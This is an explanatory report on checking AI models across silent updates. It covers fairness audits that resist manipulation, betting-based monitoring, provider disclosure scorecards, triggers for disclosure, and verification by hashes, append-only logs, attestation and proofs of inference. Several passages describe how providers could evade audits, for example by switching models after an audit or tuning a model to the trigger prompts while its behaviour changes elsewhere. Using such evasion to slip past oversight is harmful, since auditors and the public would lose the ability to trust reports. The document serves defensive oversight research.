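Repeating a full audit after every detected change would be expensive, especially if the model changes every few weeks. Researchers have therefore asked whether an auditor could design the first audit so that its result also applies to later versions. Most of their theory concerns yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and one measure of fairness.

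### The same gap from a different model

The measure is statistical parity, the difference between two groups' approval rates:

*μ* = |P(approved, given group A) − P(approved, given group B)|

A value of zero means the model approves both groups equally often. An example of such a metric is the gap in funding rates that Facchini measured between two groups of founders.

Some updates don't change the gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose a lender has ten applicants in each group, and its model approves six from group A and four from group B, a gap of 20 points. After an update, the model rejects three of those six and two of those four, and approves the same number of previously rejected applicants from each group. Half of the 20 applicants now get a different answer, but the approval rates are still 60% and 40%. An audit that reported only the gap would still be correct, but that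 wouldn't help the five applicants who had lost a loan.

### Holding the company to its answers

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that passes an audit and then switches to a more profitable model. They assume that the new model must give the same answers as the old one to every question in the audit, because the auditor could ask again and notice any difference. They call an audit manipulation-proof if every model the company could switch to under this rule has a gap close to the auditor's estimate.

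A random sample can give an accurate estimate without being manipulation-proof. Suppose a lender refuses everyone in group B and has 1,000 applicants in group A. The auditor asks about 500 of them at random, learns that the model approves 200, and correctly estimates the gap in approval rates at about 40 percentage points. If the lender can use any model for group A, it can refuse or approve all of the other 500 after the audit. The gap could then be anywhere from 20 to 70 points without contradicting any answer in the audit.

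A manipulation-proof audit can require far more answers than random sampling. In a similar example of Yan and Zhang's, about 24 random answers are enough to estimate the gap to within 25 points with 90% confidence, however many applicants there are. A manipulation-proof audit with the same tolerance has to cover at least half of the applicants.

An auditor who knows what type of model the company uses can do much better. Suppose the lender approves everyone above a cut-off credit score and will keep using a rule of this kind. The auditor can find the cut-off among 1,000 applicants with about ten questions, by asking about the applicant with the middle score and halving the range each time. Any later cut-off that fits those answers approves exactly the same people. This makes the audit manipulation-proof, but it also means the lender can't change any of its decisions without contradicting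 its answers.

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) argues that this is a general problem with the approach. The number of questions grows with the number needed to reconstruct the model, so a company that has to keep all those answers the same can hardly update anything. Yan and Zhang's method may leave some freedom to update, because it stops once all the remaining models have nearly the same gap. But finding the best possible questions is computationally intractable for large classes of models, and their practical version may need more questions.

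With flexible models, by contrast, a few answers reveal almost nothing about the rest. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a company's models can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling. If an auditor checked 10% of each group, the gap between groups could still move within a range of 180 points out of a possible 200. In tests on tables of data about people, companies could usually choose the type of model that was hardest to audit and lose less than 1% in accuracy. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than the ability to ask a model questions.

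### Agreeing on the permitted updates

Ajarra and Basu start instead from the updates a company might make. The company gives the auditor a random sample of cases the old model has decided and describes the models it may switch to, which Ajarra and Basu call the strategic class. The auditor doesn't need to know what type of model the old one was. The auditor then tries to find the prospect class, which is the set of models in the strategic class whose gap is within a set tolerance of the old model's.

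Suppose the lender with the 20-point gap proposes four replacements, and the tolerance is 5 points.

| Model | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap | In prospect class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement 1 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 20 points | Yes |
| Replacement 2 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 20 points | Yes |
| Replacement 3 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 20 points | Yes |
| Replacement 4 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 points | No |

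A weak audit has to find one model that preserves the gap, such as replacement 1. A strong audit has to find all three such models and exclude the fourth. It is more useful to a company that hasn't yet decided which model it wants.

Some of these results are odd. Replacement 3 qualifies even though it reverses which group the lender favours, because the measure ignores direction. Replacement 4 fails because it halves the gap. A regulator would probably prefer to set a maximum gap, which would let the company make improvements.

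Ajarra and Basu prove that both kinds of audit are possible for any finite class of models. For a weak audit, the number of cases the auditor needs grows with the logarithm of the number of permitted models. With a 5% chance of error, going from 1,000 permitted models to a million raises the number of cases by a little under 60%. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of cases.

Most real classes are infinite, since a model's weights can take any value. The standard measure of such a class's flexibility is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible combination. For straight-line rules with two inputs it is three, so there is some set of three cases for which these rules can produce all 2³ = 8 combinations of approvals and refusals.

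An audit of statistical parity (SP) doesn't need to distinguish all eight combinations. If two of the three applicants belong to group A, approving either one alone gives the same gap in approval rates. Ajarra and Basu therefore define an SP dimension that counts only combinations that treat the groups differently. For *n* cases, with *a* from one group and *b* from the other, they count 2<sup>*n*</sup> + *n* − 2<sup>*a*</sup> − 2<sup>*b*</sup>. In this example that is 8 + 3 − 4 − 2 = 5, and the SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of 5, about 2.3.

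By this formula, the SP dimension is at most one lower than the VC dimension when the largest set of freely labelled cases includes both groups. Auditing the gap across a whole class of models therefore takes nearly as much data as learning a model from that class.

According to Ajarra and Basu, a weak audit is possible only if the SP dimension is finite, and neither kind of audit is possible for a class with infinite VC dimension. Their proof assumes that the largest set of freely labelled cases always includes both groups. This isn't true of every class (the lender that refuses everyone in group B is an exception), so the exact condition may need refining. An auditor can still estimate the gap of any single model from a random sample, however complex the model, but it is harder to vouch for a whole class of models in advance.

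The experiments used two small datasets, one on reoffending by criminal defendants in the US (COMPAS) and one on students' exam results. The old model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, and the company could replace it with a small neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Because there are infinitely many possible models of each type, Ajarra and Basu sampled a limited number. In one case, only 7.5% of the sampled models preserved the gap, and the method identified them from 200 labelled cases.

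The results for the gap itself are less clear. Ajarra and Basu write that the error stayed below their tolerance of 0.005, but their summary of the results with 1,000 cases lists errors of 0.023 for COMPAS and 0.008 for the students. An error of 2.3 points may be acceptable in practice, but it is more than four times the tolerance. They have since published the work as *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates*.

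### What the auditor has to know

Yan and Zhang's auditor has to know the type of model, which group each person belongs to, and who the model will be used on. Ajarra and Basu's auditor needs a random sample of real decisions with group labels, and a full description of the permitted replacements. If the company switches to a model outside that description, the audit doesn't cover the new model, and an outsider with only API access might not be able to detect the switch.

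Both methods also assume that the population stays the same. A new model may match the old one's gap on last year's applicants and still have a different gap on this year's. A fairness result could therefore become outdated without any update to the model, as Instacart's accuracy figure did.

Regulators can require some of this information, as they do for medical devices when they approve a plan for future changes. Most users of hosted language models can't require it, since the contracts that Facchini read don't guarantee a stable model.

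### Betting against the model

An auditor can avoid predicting updates by testing the live system continuously. Continuous testing also helps when the system changes during an audit. Full audits can take several months, and *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

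Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, imagine a sceptic who starts with £1 and bets that the model is unfair. At each step the sceptic chooses a stake and then sees one new decision from each group. The sceptic's wealth *K* changes as follows:

*K<sub>t</sub>* = *K<sub>t−1</sub>* × (1 + *λ<sub>t</sub>*(*a<sub>t</sub>* − *b<sub>t</sub>*))

Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the model approves the applicant from group A and 0 if it refuses, and *b<sub>t</sub>* is defined the same way for group B. The stake *λ<sub>t</sub>* depends only on earlier results. With a stake of 0.4, the sceptic's wealth rises by 40% when the model approves only the applicant from group A, falls by 40% when it approves only the one from group B, and otherwise stays the same. A negative stake is a bet that the model favours group B.

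If the model is fair, the sceptic can't expect to make money with any stake. If the model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a constant stake of 0.4 would turn £1 into £20 after an average of about 80 pairs of decisions.

The auditor declares the model unfair when the sceptic's wealth reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. If *α* is 5%, the threshold is £20. Ville's inequality guarantees that, if the model is fair, the chance of ever reaching this threshold is at most *α*.

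Suppose 1,000 sceptics each bet £1 against a fair model and stop if they reach £20. Because the bets are fair, the group can't end up with more than its original £1,000 on average, so on average at most 50 sceptics can reach £20. This limit covers the whole run, so the auditor can check after every decision without raising the risk of wrongly concluding that a fair model is unfair, whereas repeating an ordinary test would raise it.

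Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Without a correction for repetition, the ordinary tests raised far too many false alarms. With the correction, they usually took longer than betting to detect unfairness. In another experiment, the researchers used a fair model for 400 steps and then switched to an unfair one. Betting still detected the unfairness and kept false alarms within the limit.

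The method needs no description of the models the company might use, but it can detect an unfair update only after the update has affected people. Halving the size of a gap makes it take at least four times as long to detect, and the test may miss a brief gap entirely. The model may therefore be unfair even if there is no alarm.

Auditors can also allow for a small gap between the groups' approval rates. The sceptic then splits the £1 between two bets, one that group A's rate is higher by more than the allowed gap and one that group B's is. Each bet has to multiply its stake by 2/*α* to raise an alarm, or by 40 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

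### How far this reaches language models

An employer that screens job applicants with a hosted language model could use the betting test almost unchanged if it recorded the applicants' groups. Because the test uses only the decisions, it would also cover changes to filters, prompts or routing. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends the method to several streams of data, which could help when a bias moves from one outcome to another.

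The older guarantees are harder to apply to language models. Yan and Zhang's rule that the company must keep its answers the same doesn't suit a language model, whose answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed. Ajarra and Basu allow for random answers, but their method needs data in proportion to the SP dimension, which would probably make it impractical for a model with billions of weights. They leave language models to future work.

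An auditor has to score most language model answers before comparing them, because they aren't approvals or refusals. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a betting test that sends each prompt to an old and a new model, scores both answers for some behaviour, and raises an alarm if the scores differ by more than a set tolerance. The test requires access to the old model, which the provider may have retired.

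The scorer is often another language model, which can also change. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports that a common monitoring test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. A betting test kept false alarms within its limit.

A developer could also promise in advance which decisions an update will not change. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) has the developer describe the kinds of input on which a language model's decisions may change, and publish a hash of that description before training. The developer then runs the old and new models side by side on real requests and counts every changed decision outside the description as leakage. This can be done without knowing the correct answers, and certificates for successive updates can be combined into a limit on total leakage. But the count measures only whether decisions changed, so an update could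 make the model less fair on the described inputs and still pass.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) comes closest to a guarantee about versions that don't exist yet. Its method calculates a region of weights around the current model within which a specified behaviour is certain to hold. The developer can then fine-tune the model inside that region without proving the result again. The method works for some fine-tuning of large models, but it requires access to the weights, and the guarantee covers only the specified behaviour. Someone using the model through an API would still have to trust that the provider was serving weights from inside the region.

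## Do companies disclose enough to link a safety report to the model being served?

Few users of a hosted model could check a mathematical guarantee about its weights. Most rely on the provider's safety report, often called a system card or model card, which gives the results of tests the provider ran before release. A hospital choosing a chatbot, for example, might look up how often the model gave dangerous medical advice in those tests. That figure is useful only if the hospital will use the model the provider tested.

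Abraham and Bucknall call the link between a safety report and the served model the chain of custody. To follow it, an outsider has to connect the identifier the API returns, the snapshot the provider tested, and the content policy that applied to that snapshot.

### What nine providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall created the Silent Updates Scorecard, a list of 29 questions about what a provider makes public, to find out how far outsiders can follow this chain. They scored OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The average was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. Cohere's percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it.

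The totals mix many kinds of disclosure, so the individual answers are more informative.

| What outsiders can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versions or dates in model names | 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| A documented way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots behind each alias | 2 |
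| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to verify that the API serves the tested model | 0 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but they leave out the information that would tie the results to the system they serve. For GPT-5, OpenAI published a forty-page system card with safety scores for several variants, including gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. But developers request the model from the API under names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI did not state in the card which snapshot had produced the scores, so an auditor who wanted to repeat the tests would have to guess which snapshot to use.

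Anthropic came closest to fully linking its safety report to the model it serves. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company states that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which developers can request by a fixed name. For some dangerous capabilities, though, it reported the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate the worst case, but some of the scores therefore don't describe the model customers use. Customers also have to trust that the name still gives them the weights, system prompt and filters that Anthropic tested.

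No provider gives outsiders a way to check whether the model being served is the one its safety report describes. Meeting this standard is hard but possible, since Replicate's content hashes already provide part of such a check for the models it hosts. All the providers also failed a question about whether they tie their content policies to particular model versions. That seems less serious, because these policies mostly govern what customers may do, and a company has good reasons to keep one policy for its whole service.

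One person did all the scoring and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not score the providers again, so a second rater might have reached somewhat different totals. The zeros are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation, archived pages and appendices for counterexamples before accepting them. Meta's score may be too low, since parts of its API were open only to people on a waiting list. The scores cover only what companies make public, so a company with a low score may still keep good records internally.

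Some models have no safety report of their own. According to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 with a system card for Thinking only, even though Pro was probably the best model in the world at several dangerous tasks. This gap goes back at least to o3-pro, an earlier model. OpenAI may have tested the Pro models privately, but outsiders have no results to link to them.

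### Two other reviews

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reviewed seven developers and six hosting companies and reached a similar conclusion. None of the 13 had public documents that met the study's full chain-of-custody criterion. The criterion also required providers to explain clearly when a change in behaviour leads them to repeat their tests or narrow their earlier safety claims.

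The study included four small tests of deployed models. One examined safety responses that redirect the user instead of refusing, and another compared endpoints for DeepSeek V3. The third compared languages within a single deployment, and the last repeated prompts over 30 days under settings meant to remove randomness. The tests showed that behaviour can vary in each of these ways, but not why. If two endpoints for DeepSeek V3 behave differently, an outsider can't tell whether the cause is a filter, quantization or another version of the model. The differences between languages suggest that a safety result in English may not hold in another language, but they are not evidence of an update.

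*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an older and broader survey, gives a more favourable picture of updates. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but part of the fall may come from a harder test, because 55 of the indicators were new and some of the others had become stricter.

All 13 companies published a changelog, and they averaged 69% on the indicators about releases. But six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) had no published protocol for versioning and retiring models, and a changelog does not replace such a protocol. DeepSeek's changelog dates every upgrade behind deepseek-chat, but a customer reading it in 2025 could not have known when the next upgrade would come.

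Companies scored an average of 43% on the indicators for monitoring after release. These indicators include how outsiders can report flaws, whether the company discloses misuse, and whether it promises not to sue researchers acting in good faith. IBM scored 100%, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero. Only four companies had tested their model's risks before release and published the results with it, and only IBM provided enough code and prompts for others to repeat the tests.

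Abraham and Bucknall cite the index as evidence that disclosure after deployment is one of the weakest areas. That is true of information about how people use the models (25%) and the models' effects (29%), but not of changelogs, whose better result is based on whether companies have one. The Scorecard also covered the changelogs' contents, and most recorded launches and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour.

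### One model in a chatbot, an API and a cloud service

A provider may offer the same model in its own chatbot, through its API and through cloud companies such as Amazon. None of the seven providers with a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for developers. A regulator investigating complaints about a chatbot therefore can't be sure that the findings apply to products built on the API. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o through the chatbot and through the API and found a large difference.

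Developers and cloud companies also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere withdrew one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it until August 2026. Such delays can help an auditor who needs to repeat a test, unless the cloud company has added its own filters, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models.

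In June 2026, *the name is not the model* measured a difference of this kind by sending the same 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview through Google's API and through OpenRouter at the same time. Each request came with a system prompt telling the model to be as helpful as possible. A panel of 11 AI graders judged that the model had complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. In a later test, two routes within OpenRouter also differed widely, although both returned the same dated version identifier.

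Results under that identifier also changed over time. Over twelve days, the share of requests that the model explicitly accepted through OpenRouter fell from 57% to 19%. Someone who recorded the full version name on the first day could not have relied on it to predict the model's behaviour on the last day.

These tests covered one preview model and one intermediary, and most used each prompt only once. Between two runs three days apart, 36 of the 100 individual decisions changed, even though the total stayed at 57. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 percentage points, but a single case can't show how common such gaps are. The cause is also unknown. A hidden system prompt or a different policy setting could explain the gap without any difference in the weights.

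### Who is allowed to test

Outsiders could make up for some missing disclosures by running their own tests, if their contracts allow it. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere's terms prohibit using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which a company could try to apply to benchmarking. The hosting company Together AI also prohibits benchmarking.

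The figure of six probably overstates the problem for academics, because five of the six providers have clauses about competing products, which academics rarely make. Competitors face a greater risk. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports. But a vague clause can also discourage a small research group that may be unable to afford a dispute or finish its study without access.

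Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. Lawmakers would have to word the commercial condition carefully, since firms usually charge employers for bias audits.

### What users need to know about an update

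Even if a company published every change, the people affected might not learn anything useful. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, introduced the idea of update opacity, the problem of unexplained changes in a system's output. In one of his examples, a doctor enters identical findings for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The doctor has no way to find out whether the second diagnosis is a correction or a new mistake.

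Updates can also make experienced users temporarily worse at their jobs, because what they have learned about when to trust the system may no longer be true. Hatherley cites experiments in which people and AI performed much worse together after an update and recovered only as the users adjusted. An update can therefore cause harm in the first weeks even if it improves the model's average accuracy.

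Hatherley gives two reasons to hold AI to this standard even though human experts also change their minds and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. A colleague can explain a change of mind when asked, and one AI system can influence millions of decisions. The first reason doesn't distinguish AI from guidelines, because a doctor can't ask a guideline why it changed either. He accepts that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur, and mentions the confusion among doctors over rules on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

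One remedy is an update card, a short document listing changes in a model's performance, training data and known limits. Hatherley thinks these would be impractical for a system that changes every other day. They would also describe the model in general, while a doctor using the model wants to know about one patient.

Another remedy is to limit how many new errors an update introduces in cases the old model got right. The compatibility score is the share of those cases that the new model also gets right. Suppose the old model was right in 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right in 850, including 720 of the original 800. Accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, but the compatibility score is 90%, and users who had learned to trust the old model will encounter 80 new errors. Developers can aim for a higher score, but they usually have to give up some of the accuracy gain.

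Ferrario and Hatherley work out how a provider could set a threshold for telling users about updates without overloading them. Before deployment, the provider chooses a set of measures and records their values. After each update it measures them again and adds up the differences:

Δ = Σ |*m<sub>i</sub>*(now) − *m<sub>i</sub>*(at deployment)|

If Δ exceeds a threshold *ε*, the provider tells users about the update. Δ is a simple sum here, but it could take other forms, such as one that gives some measures more weight than others.

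Their main example is a system that advises emergency doctors on stroke patients. After new scanner software changes the images, the provider retrains the model. Its overall accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends transferring some elderly patients to a specialist centre more often. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.91 to 0.92, the false-alarm rate falls from 0.12 to 0.11, and the share of patients over 75 whom the system would transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.38. Then Δ = 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.10. If the threshold is 0.05, doctors would see a short notice on screen that advice for patients over 75 may have changed, and auditors would get a full record.

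The method depends heavily on the choice of measures. If the provider had not tracked patients over 75, Δ would have been only 0.02 and the doctors would have heard nothing.

A record of these notices would also help after something goes wrong. Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a patient who deteriorates because a doctor relied on the system four days after an update without knowing it had changed. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

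The overload argument is convincing for an emergency doctor with minutes to decide, but it is a much weaker objection to a complete public log, which nobody has to read until they need it. A provider could record every change for auditors and alert users only to the important ones.

### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for what a provider should do after a change, to replace vague legal terms such as "material change". They describe three triggers:

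- A capability trigger applies when benchmark scores or refusals shift beyond a set amount, or when the model gains a dangerous ability it did not have before. The provider then has to repeat the full safety evaluation.
- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large set of prompts change by more than a set amount. The provider then has to update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a part around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, retrieval, routing, tools or the computing budget for each answer. The provider then has to log the change within a fixed period.

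They give no final numbers for the thresholds. *RADE* (2026) offers one simple measure of drift, the chance that two consecutive versions choose a different type of outcome for the same request:

*D* = P(*g<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) ≠ *g<sub>t+1</sub>*(*x*))

Here *g<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) is what version *t* does with request *x*, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a person. If 30 outcomes change in a set of 1,000 requests, *D* is 3%. *D* doesn't count changes in what an answer contains, so it would be zero even if a model answered the same questions as before but began getting them wrong.

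The triggers would treat three common changes quite differently.

| Change | Capability trigger | Drift trigger | Component trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Only if the effect is large | Possibly | Yes |
| Quantized model | Probably not | Possibly | Probably not |
| Retrained model | If the effect is large | Probably | No |

The component trigger works well for a new system prompt. Anthropic's 100-word cap on Claude Code's answers lowered two models' scores by only 3% on one test, which might not have reached a capability threshold. *D* could also have missed the change because the models were still answering. A component trigger would have required a log entry however small the effect. Small changes can matter because, as *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) argues, the effects of different components can build on one another. The deadline for the log entry would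 have to be short. Anthropic removed the cap after four days, so an entry due within a week could have appeared after users no longer needed it.

Abraham and Bucknall classify quantization as a change to the model itself, but their list of components omits it, so a provider might have to disclose it only if a test registered a large enough effect. Tests can easily miss such effects. According to Tech Policy Press' *the model you audit is not the model you ship*, compressed models looked harmless on the usual tests but produced stereotypes in 24% to 27% of their answers to open-ended questions. Because the rate varied so little across the levels of compression examined, this is better evidence that standard tests miss the problem than that compression causes it. Adding numerical precision to the list would be a simple fix, and Together AI already publishes the precision of the models it hosts.

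When a provider retrains a model, the changes it detects depend heavily on how it compares the versions. DeepSeek's March 2025 release raised a mathematics score by about 20 points, enough to meet almost any capability threshold. But *SURE*, by Han, Jung and Lee, warns that an update can improve a model's overall safety score while bringing back failures that an earlier version had avoided. Suppose the old model passes 900 of 1,000 safety prompts, and the new one fixes 50 of the failures but fails 30 prompts that the old one passed. The pass rate rises from 90% to 92%, but a prompt-by-prompt comparison shows that 80 results have changed and that 30 of them are new failures. Han and colleagues propose making this comparison before each release and using it to decide whether to release the update, block it or refer it for further review.

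If a retrained model stayed below both thresholds, the provider would not have to log the update, even though it would have to log a one-word change to the system prompt. It would make more sense to log every change to the weights and use the thresholds only to decide what else the provider must do.

Frequent small updates can also add up to a large change that comparisons of consecutive versions miss. If each update changes 2% of outcomes and the threshold is 5%, no single update will reach it, but ten updates could change as many as 20% of outcomes. At its fastest pace, Cursor could make ten updates to Composer in about two days. Ferrario and Hatherley avoid this problem by always comparing the current system with the one users had at deployment.

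### Tuning to the thresholds

Providers could also train a model to keep its results steady on the prompts used for the triggers while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall accept this objection and suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, though they expect this only to reduce the problem. New prompts make it harder to compare results from different dates, so a tester would probably want to keep some old ones and add some new ones each time.

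Component triggers are harder to game because they depend on whether the provider made a change, not on a test score, but they still rely on the provider to report changes honestly. Outside monitors might notice that a model's answers had changed on a day with no log entry, but they usually couldn't identify the component responsible. If the provider had logged a harmless change that day, outsiders would struggle to prove that it had omitted another.

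## Can updates be recorded so that outsiders can verify them?

Cryptography and secure hardware can reduce how much outsiders have to trust a provider's changelog. Some companies have also begun to let outside assessors work within the company.

### What a useful record contains

Suppose a hospital's chatbot runs on a hosted model, and the provider switches to a compressed version to save money. A useful record of the update might look like this.

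| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | med-2026-03-03, replacing med-2026-01-12 |
| Date | 3 March 2026, rolled out between 09:00 and 17:00 |
| Component changed | Weights, from 16-bit to 8-bit precision |
| Reason | Lower running cost |
| Tests run | 2,000 medical questions, 1,000 harmful requests |
| Results | 88% of medical answers correct (89% before), 97% of harmful requests refused (no change) |
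| Approver | Head of model releases |
| Rollback point | med-2026-01-12, kept for one year |

The rollout times matter because a patient who used the chatbot at noon could have reached either version. Naming the approver gives a regulator someone to question. The rollback point lets the provider undo the update and lets an auditor test the two versions side by side.

Someone might use this record to argue that the provider changed the model on 3 March, that patients now get answers from the version named in the record, or that the change was safe. Each claim needs different evidence. A dated entry that nobody can alter shows only that the provider announced a change. Confirming that patients' answers come from the named version requires some kind of check on the servers. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the compressed model is safe, because the evidence for safety depends on how good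 the tests were.

Many developers would not fill in such a record voluntarily. Verma, Padh and Thelisson report in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that developers often see documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry. A provider could make the record mandatory by setting up its release software to reject any change that lacks a complete one.

### Content hashes

Changing a single bit of a file gives it a completely different hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If a provider publishes the hash of its weights, it can't later give an investigator different weights and pass them off as the originals. Hashing takes very little computation because it requires only one pass through the file.

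Replicate identifies its deployments by hash and keeps old versions available under their hashes. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link between a name and a model they found at any company. A tester who wrote down the hash can return to the same version months later. But Replicate reports the hash, so customers still have to trust the company to run the version it names. Anyone can download an open model and recompute its hash, but recomputing a closed model's hash requires access to its weights.

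A hash covers only the files that went into it, so the provider also has to hash the system prompt, filters and routing rules to cover them. The hash of a short text can reveal its contents, because someone could guess the wording of a new line in the system prompt, hash each guess and look for a match. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and showing that number only to auditors.

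### Append-only logs

A provider could still replace a published hash on its website and deny that the old one was ever there. A transparency log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones, makes such a replacement easy to detect. Browsers already rely on such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates.

The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one code is left, called the root. For four entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄:

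root = H(H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄))

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₄ and H(*h*₁, *h*₂). Anyone can combine these with *h*₃ and check that the result equals the published root. In a log with a million entries, the proof needs about 20 codes, or 640 bytes if each code is 32 bytes long. Altering an old entry would change the root.

Someone outside the company has to keep copies of the roots, because otherwise the company could show one log to a regulator and another to the public. Outsiders also can't tell from the log whether its entries are true or complete. If the company edits a safety filter without recording the change, every check on the log will still pass.

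### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware signs an attestation, a certificate that identifies the program. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how a customer's software can compare the certificate with the published hash of the program's public source code and send an encrypted prompt only if they match. If public logs store the certificates, an auditor can check months later what ran on a given day.

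Attestation can cover most of the served model if the program accepts only weights, prompts and filters whose hashes are in the log. The model runs as ordinary software, so this should take far less computation than a cryptographic proof. Attestation is useful even if the provider doesn't publish its code, because outsiders can still see that the program is the same one as last month.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation only moves the trust to the chip maker. Customers have to rely on its signing keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from signals such as timing. Attestation also limits providers to chips that support it, which Song says excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A router outside the protected area could still send some customers to a different machine, and they would notice only if their software checked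 the certificate every time. Chat app users would have to rely on the app to make that check. Even so, according to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, which is built on this kind of hardware.

### Proving that a model gave an answer

To use a cryptographic proof of inference, a provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The provider can then prove that those weights produced a particular answer from a particular prompt. Outsiders can check the proof without trusting a chip maker.

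Such proofs are practical only if checking one takes much less work than running the model. The provider turns each step of the calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, into a claim that two polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable can have the same value at no more than *d* points. If the checker picks one of *N* points at random, a false claim passes with probability at most *d*/*N*. With *d* = 100 and *N* = 2¹²⁴, that is less than one in 10³⁵. Some steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, are hard to express as addition and multiplication. For these, the provider proves that its values all come from a table agreed in advance.

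*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) was the first such system built for language models. In the paper's example, a law enforcement agency wants to know whether a model's answers are genuine, while the company wants to keep its weights secret. FlashProve, a prototype described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) handle larger models.

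| System | Largest model tested | Cost of proving | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Up to 15 minutes | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve | 401 billion parameters | 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model | 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times the cost of running the model | 141 MB | No |

FlashProve's overhead figure comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and its other figures come from Solberg. FlashProve was tested on a model that uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a request of 4,096 tokens on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. Sable suits only open models, because about 20,000 of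 its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

Both new systems use whole numbers to avoid rounding differences, so the provider must convert the model before it can prove anything. Solberg found that the converted version of one model agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Converted versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals in general knowledge and mathematics. Adopting such a system would itself be an update, and the provider would need to repeat its safety tests on the converted model.

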